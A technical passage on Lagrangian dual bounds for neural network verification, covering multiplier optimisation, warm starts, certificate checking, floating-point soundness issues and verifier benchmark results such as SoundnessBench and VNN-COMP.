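Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, consider rules of the form $F(x, y) \le 0$, where $y$ is the network's output for input $x$ and $F$ need not be linear. Let $Y$ be a box of limits on the output. A rule is *convex-relaxable* if there is an efficient way to construct a compact convex set $\mathcal{C}$ such that

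$$\{(x, y, t) : t = F(x, y),\; x \in \mathcal{S}_{in},\; y \in Y\} \subseteq \mathcal{C}.$$

The verifier replaces the equation $t = F(x, y)$ with the condition that $(x, y, t)$ lies in $\mathcal{C}$, relaxes the activation functions as usual, and maximises $t$. True states remain feasible, so the maximum is again a valid bound. The Lagrangian bound can also use $\mathcal{C}$, which adds one convex inner problem of maximising $t$ plus linear terms in $x$ and $y$ over $\mathcal{C}$.

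Their first rule concerns the meaning of labels. Mistaking a cat for a dog is less serious than mistaking it for a truck, so each label $j$ has a distance $d_j$ from the true label. The rule limits the expected distance under the classifier's softmax probabilities to a threshold $\tau$. Multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, gives

$$\sum_j (d_j - \tau)\, e^{y_j} \le 0.$$

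Qin and colleagues relax each exponential to the region between its curve and the line joining its endpoints. In the Lagrangian bound, we can instead treat the exponential as a final activation function with $c_j = d_j - \tau$ and use the closed form given earlier.

On CIFAR-10, they took the distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and set $\tau = 0.23$. For changes of up to 6/255 per pixel, the share of images they verified was within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which an attack found no counterexample. But the rule is lenient. Their distance table implies that a classifier giving every label a probability of 10% would satisfy it on every image, because the highest average distance, for aeroplanes, is 0.225.

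The second rule requires the expected error in a sum of $N$ digits to be at most 1. This differs from the 2018 task, which bounds the worst error of the predicted labels under a shared budget. The expectation contains products of $N$ softmax probabilities, and clearing the denominators leaves $10^N$ exponentials. The paper's appendix gives the following gaps between the verified share and the share that survived an attack:

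| Digits added | Gap at 2/255 | Gap at 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 51.8% |

For two digits, the main text gives smaller gaps, under 1.5% and about 13%, without explaining the difference. Both sets of figures show that the relaxation loosens quickly as the number of factors grows.

Another rule in the appendix requires the classifier's entropy to be at least $E$, so that it stays somewhat uncertain. With $S = \sum_j e^{y_j}$, multiplying the entropy condition by $S$ gives $\sum_j (E + y_j)\, e^{y_j} - S \ln S \le 0$. The printed version incorrectly has $\ln S$ instead of $S \ln S$, so the reported gaps of 19.9% and about 44% may not apply to the intended rule.

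The last rule comes from physics. A small network predicts the next state of a damped pendulum from its current height $h$, horizontal position and angular velocity $\omega$. Friction removes energy, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one:

$$mgh' + \tfrac12 m l^2 \omega'^2 \le mgh + \tfrac12 m l^2 \omega^2.$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length and $g$ the gravitational acceleration, and primes mark predicted values. For general quadratic rules, Qin and colleagues replace each product of two variables with a new variable, bound it by planes like those used for products in transformers, and add a semidefinite constraint that constrains all the products jointly. The pendulum rule is simpler because each of its terms contains only one variable. Its inner problems in the Lagrangian bound are therefore scalar, once a skip connection carries the input to the last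 layer.

The system has only three state variables, which made it feasible to compare the relaxation with a brute-force search over more than 239,000 grid points. At a perturbation radius of 0.02, the search found no violation for 73.98% of test points, and the relaxation verified 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the two figures differed by 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation was about ten times faster than the search.

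The paper also compares two pendulum models. At radius 0.06, the relaxation verified 64.16% of test points for a model trained with an energy penalty and 34.53% for one trained only to predict the next state. The paper attributes the brute-force comparison to the first model, but this is inconsistent with its numbers. Adding the gap of 22.05 percentage points to 64.16% gives 86.21%, while the share of points without violations cannot rise above 73.98% as the radius grows. The numbers are compatible with the second model.

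The model with the energy penalty had a larger one-step error on test data than the other model (0.072 compared with 0.054), but over 200 steps it followed the true trajectory much more closely. Its predicted trajectory came to rest while the other model's kept swinging, so choosing by one-step test error alone would have selected the worse simulator.

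## Choosing and improving the multipliers

Lowering the bound means deciding which way to move each multiplier, and evaluating the dual function already provides this information. The inner problems return maximising values $z^{l*}$ and $x^{l*}$, which usually break the layer equations. The error left in each equation tells us how to change its multiplier:

$$r_\mu^l = z^{l*} - W^l x^{l*} - b^l, \qquad r_\lambda^l = x^{(l+1)*} - h^l(z^{l*}).$$

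### The subgradient algorithm

Dvijotham and colleagues minimise the dual function with a subgradient method. It starts from any multipliers and repeats four steps:

1. Solve the inner problems, add up their maxima to get $g$, and record the maximising values.
2. If $g$ is the lowest value so far, save it together with its multipliers. If it is at most zero, stop, because the rule holds.
3. Compute the errors $r_\mu^l$ and $r_\lambda^l$.
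4. Subtract $\alpha_t r_\mu^l$ from $\mu^l$ and $\alpha_t r_\lambda^l$ from $\lambda^l$, where $\alpha_t > 0$ is the step size. Leave $\lambda^{L-1}$ at $-c$.

A positive error in $z = Wx + b$ means the maximising state has a larger $z$ than the network would compute. Lowering $\mu$ reduces how much that excess adds to the Lagrangian.

To see that the errors form a subgradient, keep the maximising state fixed and change the multipliers to $(\lambda', \mu')$. The state is still permitted, and its Lagrangian changes linearly, so

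$$g(\lambda', \mu') \;\ge\; g(\lambda, \mu) + \sum_l r_\mu^l \cdot (\mu'^l - \mu^l) + \sum_l r_\lambda^l \cdot (\lambda'^l - \lambda^l).$$

If every error is zero, the maximising state is a true state, so the bound equals the worst violation and no other multipliers can do better. This is rare, because most networks have a gap between the best bound and the worst violation.

For each layer, an iteration multiplies once by $W^l$ and once by its transpose, which is about as much work as a forward and a backward pass in training. We can also compute the errors by writing $g$ as code and differentiating it automatically with respect to the multipliers.

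### Two runs on the two-ReLU network

The example starts with both multipliers at zero. Each neuron's maximum is at $z_k = 2$. The coefficients of the inputs are zero, so every input is a maximiser, and we break ties by choosing zero. Both equations then have an error of $2 - 0 = 2$, and the multipliers stay equal throughout.

| Step sizes | $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ | Bound | Error in each equation |
|---|---|---|---|
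| 0.3 throughout | 0 | 4 | $2 - 0 = 2$ |
| | −0.6 | 3.6 | $-2 - 1 = -3$ |
| | 0.3 | 5.8 | $2 - (-1) = 3$ |
| 0.2, then 0.1 | 0 | 4 | $2 - 0 = 2$ |
| | −0.4 | 3.2 | $2 - 1 = 1$ |
| | −0.5 | 3 | $1$ or $-3$ |

The first run returns from 0.3 to $-0.6$ and alternates between these two points forever. The program keeps a bound of 3.6. The second run reaches the minimum of 3 in two steps.

The errors do not vanish at the minimum, so a small error is not a usable stopping test. At $-0.5$, both $z_k = -2$ and $z_k = 2$ maximise the neuron's term, and they give errors of $-3$ and 1. The algorithm uses only one of them at a time, and another step of size 0.1 would raise the bound to 3.6 whichever it uses.

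### Why the bound can rise

The other cause, besides overshooting, is that a subgradient step can fail to lower the bound at any step size. Suppose we break the first tie at the input $(1, 1)$ instead. The errors are then 0 and 2, so only $\mu_2$ moves. Any step size up to 0.25 leaves the bound at 4, and a larger one raises it.

The step still brings the multipliers closer to the best ones. With a step size of 0.25, they move from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, -\tfrac12)$, and their distance to $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ falls from 0.71 to 0.5. If we break the tie in $z_2$ upwards, the next step of the same size lands on the minimum, so the successive bounds are 4, 4 and 3.

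In general, write $g^*$ for the lowest value of the dual function and $\|r\|$ for the length of the vector of all errors. The subgradient inequality implies that a step brings the multipliers closer to the best ones whenever

$$\alpha_t < \frac{2\,(g - g^*)}{\|r\|^2}.$$

In the first run at $-0.6$, this limit is $2 \times 0.6 / 18 \approx 0.067$, so the step size of 0.3 was too large. The limit shrinks as $g$ approaches $g^*$, so the step sizes have to shrink too.

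We don't know $g^*$, but verification only requires the bound to reach zero. Boris Polyak's rule can use zero as its target, which gives the step size $g / \|r\|^2$. When we check that the output is at most 3.5, the bounds on the violation are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so two steps complete the proof. If the bound cannot reach zero, as with the limit of 2.5, these steps stay too long and the run does not converge.

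### Optimisers and step schedules

Since any multipliers give a valid bound, we can add momentum, use different step sizes for different layers or switch optimisers halfway. Even a bug in the error computation only wastes time, as long as the code for $g$ is right.

De Palma and colleagues used Adam to optimise the 2018 dual. Adam divides each multiplier's step by a running estimate of the size of its past errors, which helps when errors in one layer are much larger than in another. They lowered the step size linearly from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. Constant step sizes and a $1/t$ schedule, which divides the first step size by the iteration number, did worse. De Palma and colleagues tuned these settings on a few CIFAR-10 images for one convolutional ReLU network, so the settings are only a starting point for other networks.

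The $1/t$ schedule probably fails because its steps shrink too early, even though plain subgradient steps with this schedule converge in theory. The first 100 step sizes add up to 5.2 times the first one, and the next 900 add only another 2.3 times.

De Palma and colleagues also tried a proximal method on their decomposed version of the dual. It adds a quadratic penalty for disagreement between the copies of each hidden vector, which makes the problem smoother but couples the layers again. They therefore solve it approximately, one layer at a time, using a formula for the best step size in each layer. An approximate solution of the penalised problem does not provide a bound, so they evaluate the ordinary dual function at the resulting multipliers. On average, the proximal method gave tighter bounds than Adam in the same time.

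### Half of the multipliers follow from the rest

For fixed $\mu$, the best choice of $\lambda$ has a formula:

$$\lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l, \qquad l = 1, \dots, L-1.$$

The proof is short. Take one hidden neuron with input $z$ and output $x$, and let $v = \lambda - w$ be the coefficient of $x$, where $w$ is the neuron's entry of $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$. The two inner problems choose $z$ and $x$ separately, so their total is at least what they would get with $x = h(z)$:

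$$\max_z\, [\mu z - \lambda h(z)] + \max_x\, v x \;\ge\; \max_z\, [\mu z - \lambda h(z) + v h(z)] = \max_z\, [\mu z - w h(z)].$$

The right-hand side equals the total for $\lambda = w$, since $v$ is then zero. De Palma and colleagues prove the result for ReLU networks, but this argument works for any activation function that acts on each entry separately.

An optimiser can therefore search over $\mu$ alone. In the paper's experiments, this gave consistently tighter bounds than searching over both sets of multipliers with the same Adam settings and computing time. Optimising both sets and applying the formula once at the end also tightened the bounds, but by less.

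### Where to start

If all multipliers start at zero, the first bound is the one from interval arithmetic. For a classifier, a better start sets $\mu^{L-1} = -c$ and $\lambda^{L-2} = -(W^{L-1})^\top c$, which subtracts the scores before bounding them. Suppose that one hidden value $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and that the scores are $x$ for a wrong label and $x + 0.5$ for the correct one. Zero multipliers treat the two scores as independent and bound the wrong label's score minus the correct one's by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. With the better start, $x$ cancels and the bound is $-0.5$, which proves without any optimisation that the correct label scores higher.

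A single backward pass through the network usually gives a much better start. Begin with $\lambda^{L-1} = -c$, and for each layer from the last to the first compute

$$\mu^l_k = a^l_k \lambda^l_k, \qquad \lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l.$$

The slope $a$ depends on the neuron's activation bounds $[\ell, u]$. It is 1 for a ReLU that is always on (or a final layer without an activation function) and 0 for one that is always off. For a ReLU that can be either:

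| Sign of $\lambda$ | Slope in CROWN | Slope in Kolter and Wong's method |
|---|---|---|
| negative | $u/(u - \ell)$ | $u/(u - \ell)$ |
| positive | 1 if $u \ge -\ell$, otherwise 0 | $u/(u - \ell)$ |

De Palma and colleagues prove that these multipliers reproduce the bounds of the two methods for ReLU networks. With these multipliers, all coefficients of the hidden vectors $x^l$ are zero. A ReLU that can be on or off adds $|\lambda|\,(-\ell u)/(u - \ell)$ to the bound if $\lambda$ is negative, and nothing if $\lambda$ is positive.

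In the two-ReLU network, $\lambda = -1$ and the slope is $2/4$, so both multipliers are $-\tfrac12$. The backward pass gives the minimum of 3 before the optimiser takes a step.

It does not always. Consider

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 \max(x + 1, 0) - \max(x, 0), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

which has a maximum of $\tfrac12$ at $x = 0$. The first ReLU is always on, and the second has a positive $\lambda$. With slope $a$ for the second, the bound is $\tfrac12 + |\tfrac12 - a|$. CROWN takes $a = 1$ and gets 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Kolter and Wong's slope of $\tfrac12$ gives the exact answer. On the CIFAR-10 network, however, CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average, and De Palma and colleagues start their optimisers from it. Computing both and keeping the lower one takes only one more pass.

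Present-day verifiers optimise these slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that α-CROWN gives each undetermined ReLU a slope between 0 and 1 and improves it by gradient descent, which requires one full backward pass per iteration. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses separate slopes for a neuron's upper and lower bounds, since the best slope for one may be poor for the other. Kern and colleagues use only 20 iterations with a learning rate of 0.05, after 100 iterations to initialise the slopes.

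After each step, α-CROWN must move any slope outside $[0, 1]$ back into that range, because a line through zero with slope 1.5, for example, rises above the ReLU and so isn't a lower bound. The Lagrangian dual needs no such correction. With $\mu = 1.5\lambda$ and $\lambda > 0$, the neuron's inner maximum rises from 0 to $0.5\lambda u$, so the bound gets looser but stays valid.

### Tightening the activation bounds

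The same algorithm can tighten the limits on a hidden neuron if we run it on the part of the network that ends there. Setting $c = 1$ and $d = 0$ gives the upper limit on $z^l_k$, and changing $c$ to $-1$ gives the lower limit once we flip the sign of the result. The program keeps the tighter of the old and new limits. It should work from the first layer to the last, because each run uses the limits on all earlier layers.

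Suppose the output $y$ of the two-ReLU network feeds into another neuron, $\max(y - 3.2, 0)$. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 on $y$, so this ReLU could be on or off. One subgradient step of size 0.2 lowers the bound to 3.2, so the ReLU must always be off and we can replace it with zero.

Bounding every neuron this way takes many runs. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues verified has 6,244 ReLUs. Interval arithmetic is exact for the 4,096 in the first layer, but the other 2,148 need 4,296 runs, two for each neuron. Robustness itself needs only nine. At 260 iterations per run (the number they used for the 2018 dual inside branch and bound), that is more than a million iterations for a single image. A graphics processor can do many runs for the same layer at once, because they don't depend on each other, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

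Branch and bound makes this worse, since fixing the sign of one ReLU can change the limits on every later neuron. Most verifiers therefore use CROWN or something similar for hidden neurons, which takes one backward pass per limit. For each layer, De Palma and colleagues use the better of the limits from CROWN and from Kolter and Wong's method, and they compute these only once, before the first split. This loosens the later bounds but lets the verifier get through more cases in the same time, and it was faster overall in their tests.

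### Multipliers from a second network

Optimising multipliers for every image is too slow inside a training loop. Dvijotham and colleagues avoided it in 2018 with the verifier network described earlier, and call the method predictor-verifier training. The classifier has weights $w$, the verifier network has weights $\theta$, and both minimise the average of

$$(1 - \kappa)\,\ell(x, y) + \kappa \log\big(1 + g\big).$$

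Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $g$ is the dual function at the predicted multipliers, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. As printed, the logarithm is undefined once the bound $g$ falls to $-1$, so an implementation needs a variant such as $\log(1 + e^g)$. The experiments on MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, used $\kappa = 1$, which removes the classification loss. The classifier still learns the labels, because a bound below zero also proves that it classifies the unchanged image correctly.

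The paper compares two designs for the verifier network. The direct design predicts each layer's multipliers from that layer's activations and the label. The other uses the fact that each term of the dual function contains the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers. A dynamic program would minimise such a sum exactly, so this design imitates one, with a backward pass that collects information and a forward pass that outputs the multipliers. During the first half of training, the perturbation radius grows from zero to its final value.

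The results below are error rates on test images. "Verified" is the upper bound on the error any attack could cause.

| Data and radius | Training | No attack | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
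| | Kolter and Wong | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |
| | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |

Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data. The 100% means that the verifier could not prove any image safe. This may be due to the verifier as much as the network, since on SVHN the adversarially trained network resisted the attack better. On MNIST, predictor-verifier training matched Kolter and Wong's result in 6 minutes, while their method took 5 hours on a somewhat slower processor. The CIFAR-10 result was the first nontrivial one for that dataset, according to the paper, but the classifier gets half of the unchanged images wrong, so it is of little practical use.

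The learned multipliers contributed less than these results suggest. With multipliers fixed at zero and $\kappa = 1$, the verified errors were 5.00%, 45.92% and 72.21%. The better of the two verifier designs lowered them to 4.44%, 41.52% and 70.79%. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* calls the gap surprisingly small, and reports that careful tuning of interval training alone had since reached state-of-the-art verified accuracy. Each figure comes from a separately trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the multipliers. Training on interval bounds can adjust a classifier's weights until those bounds are fairly tight, which leaves less room for better multipliers to improve them.

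Interval bounds have since become the standard choice for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to their being easier to optimise, despite being loose. Recent methods combine them with adversarial training and use a branch-and-bound verifier to compute tight bounds afterwards. Some applications use tighter bounds during training. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), for example, trains power-grid models with plain CROWN passes, omitting the slope-tuning loop to save time. Tao, Tong and Tan (2026), in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, still present predictor-verifier training as a case study, but report no new experiments on it.

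### Reusing multipliers

Related problems tend to have similar best multipliers, so the multipliers from one run are a natural starting point for the next, and branch and bound routinely reuses them. A case created by a split has tighter limits than its parent, so the parent's multipliers give it a bound at least as low as the parent's. In the two-ReLU network, for example, the parent's multipliers $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ still give a bound of 3 for the case $z_1 \le 0$, and moving $\mu_1$ to zero lowers it to 2. De Palma and colleagues start each case this way, with a first step size ten times smaller than in a fresh run. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the current form of this branch-and-bound search, in which the verifier also optimises multipliers for the constraints that the splits add.

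A verifier also needs a separate rule for when to stop optimising and split again. De Palma and colleagues begin with few iterations per case. They increase the number once the estimated gain from extra iterations, adjusted for the time they take, exceeds the recent gain from splitting.

The old multipliers also remain usable if the image, the radius or the weights change, as long as the network keeps its shape and we recompute the activation bounds. Suppose retraining changes the first weight of the two-ReLU network from 1 to 1.1. The old multipliers give a bound of 3.1 on the new network. Interval arithmetic gives 4.1, and the true maximum is 2.1.

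Exact solvers have less freedom to reuse earlier work. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reuse the search tree and the extra linear constraints that a mixed-integer solver found on an earlier problem. The solver can reuse all of this if the new problem has a smaller radius, but some constraints may be wrong if the radius is larger. When the network's weights change, it can keep the tree but has to recompute the bounds. Reuse still shortened the running time in most cases and settled some problems that the solver could not finish from scratch. They used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that they do not claim is competitive, so the gain for a leading verifier is unknown.

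*Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) applies the idea of predicting multipliers to graphical models, which describe dependencies among many variables, to help find the most probable joint state. A network outputs messages between overlapping groups of variables, and whatever a message adds to one group's score it subtracts from the other's. The total score of any joint state therefore stays the same, and the sum of the groups' separate maxima is an upper bound on the highest total score, even if the network is untrained. The messages can be used directly to compute a bound or as the starting point for an iterative optimiser. The same combination would work for neural network verification, where a verifier network could supply the first multipliers and a few subgradient steps could improve them.

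## Checking that a reported bound is valid

A saved set of multipliers is a certificate because anyone can put them into the dual function $g$ and recompute the bound without repeating the search. Dvijotham and colleagues use "certificate" in this sense in their paper on learned verifiers, where an input that violates the property is a certificate that the property is false. A checker needs to verify only the evaluation of $g$ and the activation bounds it uses, regardless of how the multipliers were found.

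### What has to come with the multipliers

Besides the multipliers, a checker needs:

- the network, including its biases, its activation functions and any processing of the input before the first layer
- the input set and the numbers $c$ and $d$ that define the rule
- the activation bounds and the method that produced them
- the number format and software of the deployed network, if the claim is meant to cover it

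The multipliers $(-0.3, -0.3)$ are a complete proof that the two-ReLU network's output is at most 3.5. The checker only has to derive the limits $[-2, 2]$ from the weights and the input set and confirm that $g$ is $-0.1$.

Evaluating $g$ once takes about as much work as a backward pass through the network, while the search may have taken hundreds of iterations. Confirming the activation limits can take much longer. Interval arithmetic needs only one forward pass, but CROWN needs a backward pass for each limit. If the dual method tightened a limit, the multipliers from that run certify it. A checker that cannot confirm the supplied limits can replace them with its own from interval arithmetic. The same multipliers then give a looser but valid bound, which may still be low enough.

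These certificates are short, with one number per layer equation. Not every true specification has one, because the best dual bound may be above zero. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that no method is likely to provide short proofs for all true specifications, because that would settle a major open problem by implying that NP equals coNP.

### Activation bounds that are too narrow

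If a limit excludes a value that the network can reach, $g$ may be too low, and we can't tell from the total. To look for this error, we can run the network on many allowed inputs and compare every neuron's value with its limits. Any value outside them proves that something is wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, ACT, that makes this comparison automatically. The limits may still be wrong even if every value falls within them, because sampled inputs rarely push a neuron to its extremes.

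Even a large error in a verifier can go unnoticed. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately shrank the input radius and the activation bounds inside two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and gave them false specifications for four convolutional networks. Neither verifier "proved" any of these until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. With less shrinkage, the relaxation was probably still too loose for a false proof to succeed.

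The fix is to recompute the limits from the input set with rules known to be correct. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and a tool that checks them automatically. In a test with bugs planted in the rules for every network operation, such as a minimum in place of a maximum, the tool detected every bug, usually within a second for basic operations. Separate code that applies the rules can still contain mistakes.

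### Inner maxima that are too low

A reported inner maximum is wrong if any permitted value of the neuron gives a larger objective. The checker can try random values in the neuron's interval, the endpoints, and the value the neuron takes on the best input found by an attack. Trying interior points would expose a sigmoid solver that checks only the endpoints. The checker should compare each neuron's term separately, because an overestimate for one neuron can hide an underestimate for another in the total.

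Sampling can show that a claimed maximum is too low, but it can't confirm that the maximum is correct. A proven formula would repair the evaluation, as would an upper bound such as the grid bound, which covers whole cells.

Approximate solvers such as gradient ascent should be used only to search for multipliers, not to evaluate the final bound, even when the multipliers are functions instead of numbers. If a reported maximum changes with the solver's starting point or rises with more iterations, the lower value was below the true maximum.

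External solvers need the same scrutiny. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers. According to Zhou and colleagues, these proofs were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

### Rounding in the verifier

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of binary digits (24 in single precision) and rounds after every operation. In single precision, $10^8 + 1 - 10^8$ gives 0. If these were the terms of $g$, the program would accept a rule whose true bound is 1.

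If a bound changes when the program adds the terms in a different order or switches to double precision, rounding error may have made it invalid. Rounding during the search for multipliers is harmless, because any multipliers give a valid bound. The activation bounds and the final evaluation still need one of three repairs for rounding error.

With directed rounding, the program sets the direction in which the processor rounds. It rounds lower limits down and rounds upper limits and the terms of $g$ up, so rounding errors can only loosen the bound.

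With a safety margin, the program accepts the rule only if $g$ is below $-m$. This is sound if $m$ is a proven limit on the accumulated rounding error. For a sum of $n$ products $a_i b_i$, standard error analysis gives the limit

$$\frac{nu}{1 - nu} \sum_i |a_i b_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \text{ in single precision},$$

barring overflow and underflow. For 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 50, this is about 0.003. A margin that merely looks generous guarantees nothing.

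The third repair is to recompute the bound exactly in a final pass. Stored weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. For a ReLU network on a box, evaluating $g$ takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, so a checker can evaluate it exactly using fractions. For linear programs, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for a similar check grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. A sigmoid's value can't be written as an exact fraction, so the checker needs an upper bound on its inner maximum.

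Free multipliers make exact checking easier. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes certificates for linear programs with constraints $Av \le b$. To prove that $c \cdot v \le \tau$, a vector $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad A^\top y = c, \qquad b \cdot y \le \tau.$$

A floating-point solver returns a $y$ that satisfies the equation only approximately, and rounding $y$ to nearby fractions usually doesn't make the equation hold exactly. But we can round the multipliers of the layer equations to three decimal places and still get a valid bound.

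### Rounding in the deployed network

An exact evaluation proves the rule for a network that computes exactly, but deployed networks round as well. The multipliers show how much this matters. Suppose the real layer computes $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l + e^l$, where the error in entry $k$ is at most $\eta^l_k$ in size. At the resulting state, the Lagrangian differs from the violation by $\sum_l \mu^l \cdot e^l$, so the violation is at most

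$$g(\lambda, \mu) + \sum_l \sum_k |\mu^l_k|\, \eta^l_k.$$

The activation bounds must contain the rounded values too. A ReLU adds no rounding error, but a sigmoid requires a similar term with $|\lambda^l_k|$. With errors of at most $10^{-6}$ per neuron, the two-ReLU certificate weakens from $-0.1$ to $-0.0999994$. Valid values of $\eta$ are difficult to find because they depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

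Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these errors. They trained small convolutional networks and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. For each dataset they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust, and then:

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
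2. They used MIPVerify to find an allowed perturbation that almost changed the label.
3. They added random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to patches of the perturbed image, keeping those that helped, until the real network misclassified it.

The final image was still inside the set that MIPVerify had declared safe. They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library:

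| Convolution method | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR-10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of them the real network already misclassified the image from step 2. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more, was the easiest to exploit.

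Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding error because their looser bounds need a larger margin. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. The Lagrangian bound should benefit in the same way, but an attacker who supplies the network can remove the protection. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose input reaches exactly zero in the worst case, and whose output is compared with a constant score of $10^{-7}$. CROWN declared the network robust, but they found misclassified inputs for all five methods. Multiplying the scores by $10^7$ at the end makes them look ordinary.

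The same trick also works against informal margins, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. One real remedy is to restrict activations to multiples of $s_0$ and weights to multiples of $s_1$. Exact sums of their products are then multiples of $s_0 s_1$, so if the error in a computed sum is less than $s_0 s_1 / 2$, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple removes the error. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

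### Testing a bound with an attack

The simplest way to test a claimed bound $U$ is to attack the network, which doesn't require knowing how the verifier works. If the attack finds an allowed input with a violation above $U$, the bound is wrong. The input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and a violation only slightly above $U$ needs to be recomputed with more precision.

Passing the test does not prove that the bound is valid, because the attack may have missed the worst input. For example, the gradient attack that gets stuck at an output of 0 on the two-ReLU network would not refute a false bound of 1. Even an attack that finds the worst input can miss a bug in the program. If the program returns 2.5 where the dual function's value is 3, no input refutes it, but the same bug could produce a false proof for another network.

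Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on cases where attacks fail. They created hidden counterexamples by training networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin while resisting attacks elsewhere nearby. Each training update included up to 300 recent attacks per example, because training on only the newest one produced no hidden counterexamples in their tests. They kept only counterexamples that survived both AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, plus 260 ordinary instances so that developers can't assume every specification is false.

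Three established verifiers have reported false specifications as proved. On a network with average pooling and nine false specifications, each with a hidden counterexample, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine when it split on neurons and six when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT wrongly verified nine and three, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 false specifications on a tanh network and two vision transformers.

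The average-pooling errors came from a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. Its code treated neighbouring pooling windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps, and returned wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed this. Verifiers that share code can make the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that a bound is valid.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition included a version of SoundnessBench. The 2026 competition also used SAT ReLU, which encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks. Because the correct verdicts are known in advance, SAT ReLU can also catch a verifier that wrongly reports a violation.

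Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples slightly outside the input set, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers counted as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output met the condition for a counterexample only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still got its points, but the result couldn't count against a tool that had proved the property.

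Eight of the 13 tools had wrong results or missing counterexamples in the main track. α,β-CROWN had one such case and 3,164 solved instances, while NeuralSAT had 94 cases and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. When the correct verdict is unknown, a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the true number of wrong results may be higher.

### Proofs and independent checkers

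Branch-and-bound verifiers need larger certificates because they have to prove every case. Marabou's proofs are trees in which each branching fixes the sign of one ReLU's input and each leaf lists multipliers, one per equation and of either sign. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and maximises the sum over the limits on the variables. A negative maximum means the equations cannot all hold, which rules out the case. This is essentially the same calculation as evaluating $g$.

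Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give a small example, with inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$o = \max(2i_2 + i_3, 0) - \max(i_1 - i_2, 0).$$

The task is to rule out $o \le -2$. If the second ReLU is off, $o$ cannot be negative. If it is on, the multipliers $(1, -1, -1, -1, 1)$ combine the five equations into

$$i_1 - 3i_2 - i_3 + a_1 - a_2 + o = 0,$$

where $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 \ge 0$ are the differences between the ReLUs' outputs and inputs. With $o \le -2$, the left side is at most $1 - 2 = -1$, so this case is impossible too.

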